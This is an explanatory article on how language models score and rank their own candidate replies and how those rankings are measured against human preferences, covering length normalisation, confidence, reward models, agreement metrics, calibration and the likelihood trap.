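# How well a model's ranking of its own outputs matches human judgement, and when showing people alternatives helps

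## What does it mean for a model to rank its own outputs?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It can produce different replies, called *candidates*, to the same question. The model or a second program can score each candidate, and sorting the candidates by score ranks them. Most products then show a person one reply, either the top-ranked candidate or a single random draw that favours high-scoring text.

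Whether a model's ranking of its own outputs is useful depends on what the score tracks. The score could track whether a reply is correct, whether people prefer it to the alternatives, or whether reading it leads someone to a better decision. These often go together, but they differ often enough that a ranking suited to one purpose may be poor for another.

A quiz question is enough to show how. Which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990? The answer is Glasgow. When Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, put factual questions to Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, one reply they recorded to this question was York. Suppose the model has five candidates:

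- "York"
- "Glasgow"
- "Liverpool"
- "I am not certain, but it may have been Edinburgh."
- "Glasgow was the first, in 1990. It followed Athens, Florence, Amsterdam, West Berlin and Paris, and Liverpool became the second British holder in 1998."

The long reply names the right city but gets one date wrong, because Liverpool's year was 2008. Only the reply "York" comes from the experiment. The other four replies and the probabilities below are illustrative.

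### From token probabilities to a score for a whole reply

Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. They depend on all the text so far, the question included. To get the probability of a whole reply, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, counting the special token that marks the end. Long products of small numbers are unwieldy, so in practice people add logarithms instead (the bar reads "given"):

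log P(reply | question) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

The total is the reply's *log-likelihood*. It is never above zero, and closer to zero means more probable.

Suppose the model gives "York" a probability of 0.40 as the first token, and then 0.90 to stopping there. The reply has probability 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and its log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of that probability, is −1.02. "Glasgow" splits into two tokens, "Gl" at 0.30 and "asgow" at 0.99, and stopping again has probability 0.90. This reply has probability 0.30 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.27 and log-likelihood −1.32, so York ranks first.

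Each additional token multiplies a reply's probability by at most one, so making a reply longer can never make it more probable. The long reply's 38 tokens have an average probability of 0.74, higher than the average for either one-word reply, but its total probability is only about one in 90,000. A system that picks by raw log-likelihood will therefore often choose the shortest option, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns.

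The usual remedy is to divide each output's log probability by its number of tokens. York's −1.02 over two tokens is −0.51, and Glasgow's −1.32 over three tokens is −0.44, so Glasgow now ranks above York. Undoing the logarithm gives 0.60 and 0.64, the geometric means of the token probabilities. Glasgow moves up only because its second fragment is nearly certain once the first is in place, which raises its average.

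| Reply | Tokens | Log-likelihood | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| York | 2 | −1.02 | −0.51 |
| Glasgow | 3 | −1.32 | −0.44 |
| Liverpool | 2 | −2.53 | −1.26 |
| Edinburgh, with a hedge | 13 | −9.1 | −0.70 |
| Long reply | 38 | −11.4 | −0.30 |

The same reversal appears in an autocomplete experiment in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (2024). After the typed words "finally, we have a third val", the system scored "entine's day" at 33% and "entine's" at 17%. It had taken the square root of the two-word suggestion's probability to offset the extra word. Without the square root, "entine's day" would score about 11% and rank below "entine's".

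Some methods divide by bytes or characters instead of tokens. Length in bytes doesn't depend on how a particular model splits words into tokens. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports that dividing by characters often worked better than dividing by tokens on two multiple-choice benchmarks, though the pattern did not hold everywhere. A normalised score is no longer a probability, as *MARS* (2024) points out, so Glasgow's 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance.

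A model's score for an answer also depends on the surrounding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held models' answers fixed and changed only the text before them. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the answers had an average length-normalised score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The order of the answers changed too. A correct answer outscored a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question, barely better than chance, and 76% of the time after the original prompt. "The model's ranking" therefore means its ranking under a particular prompt.

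The most probable text is also not always sensible. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran an exact search for the most probable reply of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. The reply was empty for 70.7% of prompts. For two versions of the model trained further on full responses, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. This happens mostly because an open-ended request has a vast number of good answers, which share the probability among them, while there is only one way to write nothing. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a paper with 2^100 equally good abstracts and training data in which one example in a trillion is junk from a list of ten bad texts. A perfectly trained model would rank one of the junk texts first, although someone sampling from it would almost never see any of them.

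This is a good reason for systems to sample instead of searching for the most probable text. Dividing by length helps prevent empty replies, but it doesn't stop a model from copying the prompt, since the copy can be as long as a real answer.

### Other sources of a ranking

Log-likelihood measures how expected a text is, so a fluent error can score highly. Calculating it also requires token probabilities, which are often unavailable to outside users. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them to outside users, that Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. Without them, outside users need another score to rank outputs.

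The simplest method is *stated confidence*, which means asking the model how sure it is. In the York reply, Qwen3-14B put its confidence at 85 out of 100. Stated figures have a reputation for being too high and too coarse. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gave the same score of 0.9 to half of the examples across 12 datasets, so the scores can't rank those examples against each other. This reputation may be less deserved for newer models. Hsiao had models grade summaries and found that on the two GPT-5 releases, stated confidence held up better than token probabilities as the grading became more subjective, while token probabilities did better on the older GPT models. Whether answers given an 85 are right 85% of the time is a question of calibration, which needs separate measures.

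Measuring agreement among samples takes more computation. We sample, for example, twenty replies, group them by answer regardless of wording, and count each group. If eight replies give York and six give Glasgow, York ranks first with a confidence of 0.40. This method, called majority voting, suits questions with one short answer. It doesn't work for poems or letters, where no two samples match, and Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) set it aside for that reason in *V1*.

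Their alternative is *pairwise self-comparison*, in which the model sees two of its own candidates side by side and rates both. On programming and mathematics problems, picking the winner of a tournament of such comparisons beat scoring each candidate alone by up to 10%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a common scale when candidates are scored separately, which lets plausible wrong solutions get high marks. Comparing every pair takes more work than scoring each candidate, since five candidates make ten pairs. Models tend to favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt, so *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) shows the model every pair in both orders and keeps a verdict only when both orders give the same one. The verdicts can also form a cycle, such as York over Glasgow, Glasgow over Liverpool and Liverpool over York, which no ranking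 can fit.

A score can also come from outside the model. One option is a judge, usually a second language model instructed to grade. Another is a *reward model*, which learns from people. Understanding where a reward model fits requires knowing about *post-training*.

A *base model* has been through only the first stage of training and can only continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Post-training is everything done after the first stage to turn the model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference tuning, which moves the model towards replies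 that people like; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Preference tuning is where the reward model usually comes in. People compare replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen reply the higher number. In the standard version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, only the difference between two scores matters:

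P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the long reply scores 2.0 and "Glasgow" scores 1.2, the reward model predicts that the long reply wins 69% of comparisons.

Rankings by log-likelihood, stated confidence, agreement and self-comparison are the model's own because they need no other program. Only the reward model's scores are fitted directly to human choices. But preference tuning also changes token probabilities, so an assistant's own ranking already partly reflects the preferences of the people who rated its replies. A general-purpose judge is separate from the model that wrote the candidates, though it has usually had similar post-training.

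### What people make of the same replies

Human judgement also takes more than one form. The most common measurement is *pairwise preference*, and its best-known source is Arena, a website where a user types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 128,000 such votes from 2024 and 2025. Users could pick a side, call a tie or reject both replies, and 15% of votes were rejections. The option to reject both measures *acceptability*, which is whether a reply is good enough at all. Someone choosing between "York" and "Liverpool" may prefer one even when both answers are useless.

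*Correctness* means agreement with a known answer, and even this needs a rule for what counts as agreement. Kim and Kang's default rule accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, so it would pass the long reply despite its wrong date. Their stricter rule requires an exact match, so it would fail the long reply because of its extra words.

In the Arena data, accuracy mattered more than any other feature of a reply, but by less than one might expect. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model mark each reply's accuracy out of 10. For a user with average tastes, a reply marked 10 beat an otherwise identical one marked 7 only 57% of the time, while a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. Together, these estimates imply that the longer reply marked 7 would beat the shorter one marked 10 about 52% of the time. Big errors mattered far more, and a reply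 marked 7 beat one marked 3 in 73% of comparisons. These figures are averages over users with different tastes, an estimated 16% of whom gave accuracy no weight.

Length is one of several features that win votes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects earlier findings that people overestimate how factual assertive replies are and prefer replies that agree with them. Sometimes the user cannot see the mistake. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in a sample of 50 and found two cases in which the user had picked the option with the most errors. Two cases show that this happens but are too few to estimate how often.

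So three of the five candidates each rank first by a different measure. "York" is the most probable. "Glasgow" is the most accurate, because it is right and contains nothing false. The long reply is very likely the best liked, because it names the right city and gives some history, and few readers would check the date that is its only error.

People also don't always prefer the advice that helps them most. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles of AI advice for people evaluating information. The style they liked best did not significantly improve their accuracy, and the style that improved it most ranked third in their preferences.

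### Showing one candidate or several

A *top-1* display shows only the highest-scored candidate, so it hides every error in the ranking. A user who sees "York", scored 0.36, cannot tell that "Glasgow" was close behind at 0.27. If the per-token score is used instead, the user sees the long reply, which has the right city and a false date, and still cannot tell that there were close alternatives.

A *top-k* display shows a fixed number k of the highest-scored candidates. Prediction sets refine this by varying the number from case to case. With k = 2 and raw log-likelihood, the user sees York and Glasgow. A user who remembers Glasgow's year can correct the ranking, but one who doesn't has two names instead of one and may choose York because it is listed first.

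How much people can gain from seeing alternatives depends on how often a good candidate ranks below the top one. Xi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate, from Qwen3-14B's internal activity, whether an answer was right. It was good at telling which questions the model could answer, but much weaker at comparing replies to the same question, where it ranked a right reply above a wrong one only 65% of the time. Picking the reply it scored highest did about as well as a majority vote. Both did far worse than *oracle selection*, which always picks a right answer when the samples contain one. In every case that makes up that gap, the model had written a right answer, but showing only the selected reply would have hidden it.

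## How is the match with human judgement measured?

A score matches human judgement in *ordering* if the candidates people like better get higher scores. It matches in *calibration* if it accurately gives the probability that people will accept a reply, so that they accept about 70% of the replies scored 0.7. A score can have either property without the other.

Suppose a model gives each of many replies a probability that people will find it acceptable, and people then judge the replies:

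| Model's score | Share people accept | Score squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.09 |

The scores on the left are perfectly calibrated. Squaring them keeps the replies in the same order, because the larger of two positive numbers also has the larger square. But the scores are no longer calibrated, since people still accept 70% of the replies whose scores fell from 0.7 to 0.49. A model can also be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank its replies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time.

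A system that shows only the top candidate just needs to rank the candidates correctly. But if people use a figure like "90% sure" to decide whether to check an answer, the figure itself has to be accurate. Some scores can rank outputs but can't be tested for calibration, because a log-likelihood of −1.32 or a reward of 2.0 is not a probability that people will like the reply. Reward scores can be tested once the Bradley–Terry formula converts them into probabilities that people will prefer one reply to another.

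### Measuring the order

Take a model that writes three candidates for each of four questions. People rank the three candidates and also judge whether each one is acceptable. In this invented dataset, each cell gives the model's score, the place people gave the candidate, and their verdict on it:

| | Model's first choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90, 2nd, accepted | 0.80, 3rd, rejected | 0.70, 1st, accepted |
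| Question 2 | 0.75, 2nd, rejected | 0.60, 1st, accepted | 0.50, 3rd, rejected |
| Question 3 | 0.65, 1st, accepted | 0.40, 2nd, rejected | 0.30, 3rd, rejected |
| Question 4 | 0.35, 1st, rejected | 0.20, 2nd, rejected | 0.10, 3rd, rejected |

It's worth collecting both kinds of judgement. In pilot studies for the dialogue dataset UPHELD, annotators struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers settled on a yes-or-no question instead (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*).

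*Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as people do. Each of the four questions has three candidates, which make three pairs, so there are twelve pairs in all. The model gets one pair right on question 1, two on question 2, and all three on questions 3 and 4. Its ranking accuracy is therefore nine out of twelve, or 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Rank correlation* puts the same information on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical order). The version called Kendall's tau is

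tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

which here is (9 − 3) / 12 = 0.5. If there are no ties, tau is always twice the ranking accuracy minus one. Spearman's rho works from the gap d between the model's rank and people's rank for each of n candidates:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

On question 1 the gaps are 1, 1 and 2, so rho is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Many papers instead report Pearson's correlation, which is calculated from the scores themselves, so it also depends on how far apart the scores are.

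The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUROC, uses the yes-or-no verdicts. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of acceptable candidates that score above a cut-off against the share of unacceptable ones that do, as the cut-off is lowered. The area under it equals the chance that a random acceptable candidate scores higher than a random unacceptable one, with ties counting half. On question 1, one accepted candidate (0.90) scores higher than the rejected one (0.80) and the other (0.70) scores lower, so the AUROC is 0.5. It is also 0.5 on question 2, and it is 1 on question 3. It can't be computed for question 4, which has no acceptable candidate, so the average is taken over the other three and is 0.67. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be used to compare scores on different scales. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning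 Models* (2026) uses it for this reason to compare stated confidence with agreement among samples.

None of these measures directly describes what a user sees, which is usually the top candidate. People accept the model's first choice on questions 1 and 3, a rate of 50%. Choosing at random would give 33%, because four of the twelve candidates are acceptable. Oracle selection would give 75%, because question 4 offers nothing acceptable to choose. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, combines the three rates into a figure called *recovery*:

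recovery = (model − random) / (oracle − random) = (50 − 33) / (75 − 33) = 40%

| Measure | This model | Random order | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| AUROC within each question | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First choice acceptable | 50% | 33% | 75% |

Recovery can be low even when the correlation looks reasonable. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 Arena prompts on a 100-point scale and compared the results with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47, but recovery was only 21%. GPT-5 gave the best reply its top score 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

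Ties caused much of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both replies the same score in about two-thirds of pairs. When the scores differed, it ranked the replies correctly 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers this to 55.2%, which is closer to what a user would experience because the system has to break ties at random. Asking GPT-5 to compare two replies directly almost eliminated ties and raised recovery from 21% to 61% on a separate set of pairs. That set included some deliberately easy pairs, which inflate both figures.

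### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model predicts which of two replies people will prefer. In each of ten pairs, it assigns a 90% probability to one reply, and people prefer that reply in six of the pairs.

A *reliability diagram* groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, and points below it are overconfident. The ten pairs make a single point at (0.9, 0.6), well below the diagonal.

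*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average confidence|

With everything in one bin, this is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each prediction and what happened, with 1 for a correct favourite and 0 for a wrong one:

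Brier score = average of (prediction − outcome)²

The six hits each contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the four misses each contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.33. Lower is better. Predicting 0.6 for every pair would have scored 0.24, and an uninformative 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The model was right more often than not, but its overconfidence made its score worse than either of these.

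The overconfidence is probably real, because if the model's favourites won 90% of the time, six or fewer wins in ten would happen only about once in 80 tries. Its size is much less certain, because with only ten pairs the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

The choice of bins can change ECE completely. Add ten more pairs in which the model is 60% sure and people prefer its favourite in nine:

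| Bins | Average confidence | Observed frequency | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bin, 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two bins, split at 0.75 | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.3 |

With one bin, the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel and the model looks perfect, although two bins show that it is badly wrong in both. Very narrow bins can make even a perfectly calibrated model look bad. If the original ten confidences differed slightly and each pair had its own bin, every observed frequency would be 0 or 1, and ECE would rise from 0.3 to about 0.42. An ECE therefore means little without its bins and the number of predictions in each, and the Brier score is a useful check on it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can also push ECE towards zero by giving its overall success rate as the confidence for everything, whereas the Brier score rewards probabilities that separate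 the cases.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports included results on many benchmarks, but none included calibration figures.

### What changes when people disagree

So far "people prefer it" has been a plain fact about each pair. Usually some people prefer one reply and some the other. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, define the *preference probability* of a pair as the chance that a randomly chosen member of some population prefers one given reply to the other. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the calibrated prediction for A is 0.6. A prediction of 0.95 picks the right winner and is still badly calibrated. (Li and colleagues go on to train judges to predict these shares.)

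A ranking has to put one reply first, so it can't show how raters are split. If 60% of raters prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, a fixed ranking can agree with a random rater at most 60% of the time, by putting A first. Over a whole dataset, the limit is the average share of raters in the majority on each pair. With equal numbers of pairs split 60–40, 80–20 and 100–0, it would be 80%.

The limit moves with the thing the ranking is compared to. For a pair on which 60% of the population prefers A:

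| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One random rater with another | 52% |
| Perfect ranking with one random rater | 60% |
| Perfect ranking with the majority of five raters | 68% |
| Perfect ranking with the majority of the population | 100% |

If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A ranking that always sides with the majority agrees with a rater 60% of the time, so a ranking can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other without any superhuman insight.

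Disagreement among raters also limits how low the Brier score can go. When raters split 60–40 on a pair, the best possible prediction scores 0.24 against individual votes, and when they are unanimous, it scores 0. Brier scores from two datasets are therefore comparable only if their raters disagree to a similar degree.

ECE can also penalise a predictor that matches human judgement exactly, if it takes the majority's choice as the truth. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. They built a predictor that copied the human vote shares, so no predictor could describe the raters better. Its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The copied shares always favoured the majority label, so the predictor was 100%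 accurate, but its average confidence was only about 75%, and ECE counted the difference as error.

Correcting a model against majority labels can therefore do harm. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made an artificial dataset in which raters split 70–30 over one group of items and agreed on the rest. They applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that uses a single setting to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority label. But it rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the label of a randomly drawn rater, because the correction had pushed the model towards certainty on items where people were divided.

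The better target is the share of votes. Baan and colleagues suggest measuring each item's *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares. For a pair of replies, it's the gap between the two percentages, so a prediction of 0.9 against a 60–40 split is off by 0.3. But this measure needs many raters. For a 60–40 pair, the observed share typically differs from the true share by about 22 percentage points with five votes, 10 points with 25, and 5 points with 100.

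*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human judgements per item for open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and compared them with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judges. The correlations were clearly lower for replies that divided the raters and for replies of similar quality. The drop for replies of similar quality is partly a statistical effect, since any correlation shrinks when the items being compared are nearly equal. Still, a system choosing between several good candidates most needs help in these cases.

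A model's own uncertainty also reveals little about where people will disagree. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four models label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each. How much a model's labels varied on a comment was only weakly related to how much people disagreed about it, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.24. Each comment had only three to five human labels, which would lower even a perfect model's correlation. But that can't fully explain the weak results, because a version of RoBERTa trained on this kind of data reached 0.47.

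### Why agreement between raters belongs beside the score

A ranking accuracy of 65% would be poor if raters nearly always agreed and excellent if they barely did. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives both numbers. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The trained model reached 65.7% accuracy. The paper also gives the experts' *kappa*, which discounts agreement that would happen by luck:

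kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, an agreement rate of 71.4% gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.43. Kappa was higher for reports on law (0.50) than for those on the arts (0.35), so the same accuracy would need to be interpreted differently in the two fields.

The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. This is a useful guide, but a model could exceed it, for the same reason that a perfect ranking can reach 60% where two raters agree only 52% of the time. Comparing a model with human agreement can also make the model look better than it is. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which rates scientific figures, an automated scorer came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two humans came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. An average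 is much easier to match than one person's rating, and *SciFigQual-Bench* warns against reading the gap as superhuman performance.

The most thorough recent example is *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of graphic designs from four image generators. Five professional designers compared each pair of pictures on nine criteria. All five agreed on 17% of pairs, and they split 4–1 on 36% and 3–2 on 47%. They agreed least on colour harmony, where the average tau between two designers was 0.10, meaning that they ordered a pair the same way about 55% of the time. They agreed most on whether the requested text appeared correctly, where the average tau was 0.22, or about 61%.

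The best ready-made scorer matched the majority of the five designers 54.3% of the time, and a small model trained on the designers' own choices matched it 61.1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues compare these figures with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%. That ceiling is inflated because their formula counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority that the designer has to match. Five people choosing at random would score 69% by this formula. If each designer is compared only with the other four, and a 2–2 tie counts as half a match, the same vote splits give about 60%. By that measure, the trained model does roughly as well as a typical designer. A paper that reports a ceiling therefore needs to publish the vote splits and the formula too.

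A single average can also hide where a model fails. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels of Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, with those of people on a sentence-reasoning task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, people agreed with each other at 0.70 and the model agreed with their majority at 0.72, so the model looked as good as a person. But on the 58% of items where every rater gave the same label, agreement between people was 1.00 by definition, and the model's agreement with them was only 0.83. The contested items hid this gap in the average, because when two people disagree, even a random third label can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of human agreement. UPHELD reports them this way, and a judge's agreement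 with the winning rating rose from 0.34 where only two of five annotators agreed to 0.63 where all five did.

A report of agreement should also say who the raters were. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. One judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality rated, and with the crowdworkers' at only 0.03 to 0.07. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low figures, because each crowdworker's ratings correlated with those of the other four at about 0.62. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did. Both groups were consistent, but they were apparently rating different things. Their procedures also differed, because the experts saw each other's first ratings before giving their final ones. The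 study can't settle which group was right, but it shows that high agreement within a panel doesn't prove the panel is measuring what matters.

### Errors that make a ranking look better than it is

The most common is to pool candidates from different prompts. In the invented dataset above, the average AUROC within each question was 0.67. Pooling all twelve candidates raises it to 0.81, because the model also gets credit for giving every answer to question 4 a low score. Those low scores help in deciding which questions to pass to a person, but not in choosing between answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case. A model answers one question correctly nine times out of ten and scores every answer 1, then answers another correctly once out of ten and scores every answer 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question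 it is 0.5. In the paper's tests of five reasoning models, token probabilities consistently separated easy questions from hard ones better than they separated right answers from wrong ones.

Pooling also inflated Landesberg's correlation of 0.47. About three-quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, and when Landesberg removed this variation, the correlation fell to 0.27.

Reward scores are especially unreliable for comparisons across prompts. Adding ten to every score for one prompt changes none of the Bradley–Terry predictions, so training on comparisons alone does not determine the overall level of a prompt's scores. *Poolwise* (2026) found that reward models' average score for a prompt correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58 on one dataset of assistant replies, but at only 0.08 to 0.24 on a dataset of Reddit posts.

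Length and position can produce agreement that has little to do with quality. Arena voters tend to favour longer replies, so a scorer that only counted words would agree with them more often than chance. The simplest check is to report how well length alone predicts people's choices, and another is to remove the effect of length statistically and see what remains. Narayanan did this for the summaries and found that the judge's ability to tell one summarising program from another hardly changed.

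Position matters whenever a judge compares two candidates side by side. If the reply people prefer comes first in 60% of a test set, a judge that always picks the first reply scores 60%. Zhu and colleagues tested general-purpose models as judges of paired pictures. When the two pictures were swapped, the models chose the same position again in 44% to 87% of pairs, which means those verdicts depended on position rather than on the picture. Zhu and colleagues counted them as ties, which left all these judges scoring between 51% and 54%.

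The last error is to treat one rater's vote as the truth. Suppose that for each pair of outputs, 75% of people prefer one and 25% prefer the other. A model that always picks the majority's favourite will match a random rater 75% of the time, and a model that picks it 90% of the time will match 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. Scoring against single votes therefore halves the difference between the two models, from 10 percentage points to 5, so detecting it takes a much larger test. For any one pair, a mismatch with a single vote is weak evidence that the model was wrong.

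Single votes are much less of a problem for calibration, because their errors average out over many items. Tao and colleagues found that correcting a model's confidence with one randomly drawn label per item worked as well as using all the votes. The label has to come from a random rater because a majority vote would bring back the false certainty.

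## Do people prefer the text and explanations a model finds most probable?

People generally rate probable text above improbable text, but their ratings fall for the most probable text. When a model writes several explanations of the same answer, people accept the most probable one more often than a random one, but they often reject it and accept one that the model ranked lower.

### The likelihood trap

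Translation researchers noticed early that searching more widely for the most probable output made translations worse beyond a certain point. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how people's quality ratings varied across the whole range of likelihoods. They gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the openings of existing texts and collected 30-token continuations. They had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

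Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. Over 30 tokens, −58 is an average of −1.94 per token, or a typical token probability of 0.14. All the texts had the same length, so the fall isn't a side effect of short replies having higher likelihoods. The extremes are easy to see in three continuations of one opening, a complaint about a company's phone menu:

| Log-likelihood | Typical token probability | What GPT-2 wrote |
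|---|---|---|
| −229 | 0.0005 | Invented names and strings of letters |
| −86 | 0.06 | A sensible continuation of the complaint |
| −23 | 0.46 | The opening again, almost word for word |

Repetitive text gets a high likelihood because the remaining words are easy to predict once a model has started copying a sentence. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each point on the curve averages only five continuations. The peak also applies only to 30-token texts from this model.

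Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's random samples had a log-likelihood above the point where quality peaked, so the decline in quality beyond that point mainly affects systems that search for the most probable text. Zhang and colleagues also tried discarding every sample above that point and favouring the more probable of the rest. This method did poorly compared with standard ones that choose one token at a time, so likelihood was a disappointing target even in the range where quality rose with it.

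### How much information good text carries

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed an explanation. In information theory, the less probable a text is, the more information it carries:

information in a text = −log P(text)

A model's *entropy* is the average information in the texts it would produce by random sampling. The hypothesis is that good text carries about this much information. Text with much less is dull, because the reader could have guessed it, and text with much more is hard to follow.

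Suppose a model writes 30 words. At each step it gives a probability of 0.5 to the most expected word and 0.1 to each of five alternatives. The expected word carries −log 0.5 = 0.69 units of information, and each alternative carries −log 0.1 = 2.30. The average per word is

0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.50

so a 30-word text carries about 45 units on average.

| Text | Information | Log-likelihood |
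|---|---|---|
| The expected word every time | 20.8 | −20.8 |
| Half expected words, half alternatives | 44.9 | −44.9 |
| An alternative every time | 69.1 | −69.1 |

The most probable text uses the expected word every time. It carries less than half as much information as the average sample, and random sampling would produce it only about once in a billion tries. About 95% of samples carry between 36 and 54 units of information. These figures are only arithmetic, but the hypothesis is also that people write text with close to the average amount of information and expect to read such text.

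Meister and colleagues generated stories and news summaries in seven ways and had five people rate each text. For each prompt, they estimated the average information of the model's outputs from 100 random samples. Stories within one standard deviation of that average got significantly higher ratings than stories outside that range. The stories people ranked last tended to carry much less information than average, meaning the model gave them much higher probability.

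The human-written stories were also close to the model's average, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had trained the model on stories from the same collection, which pulls its average towards theirs. Methods that search for probable text also tend to produce text that is both low in information and repetitive, so we can't tell from the ratings which of the two people dislike. And a text can carry the right amount of information and still make no sense.

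The hypothesis is of limited use for ranking, mainly because it describes a range and gives no order within it. In the example above, nearly every sample falls inside the range, so the hypothesis gives a reason to avoid extreme texts but doesn't help to choose among five ordinary samples. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about correctness. On mathematics and common-sense questions, answers with very low probabilities were usually wrong, but a strict cut-off separated right answers from wrong ones less well than a moderate one. The paper recommends using probability to filter out bad answers rather than maximising it. Its results don't show that the most probable answers were worse, though, because any strict cut-off also rejects some right answers.

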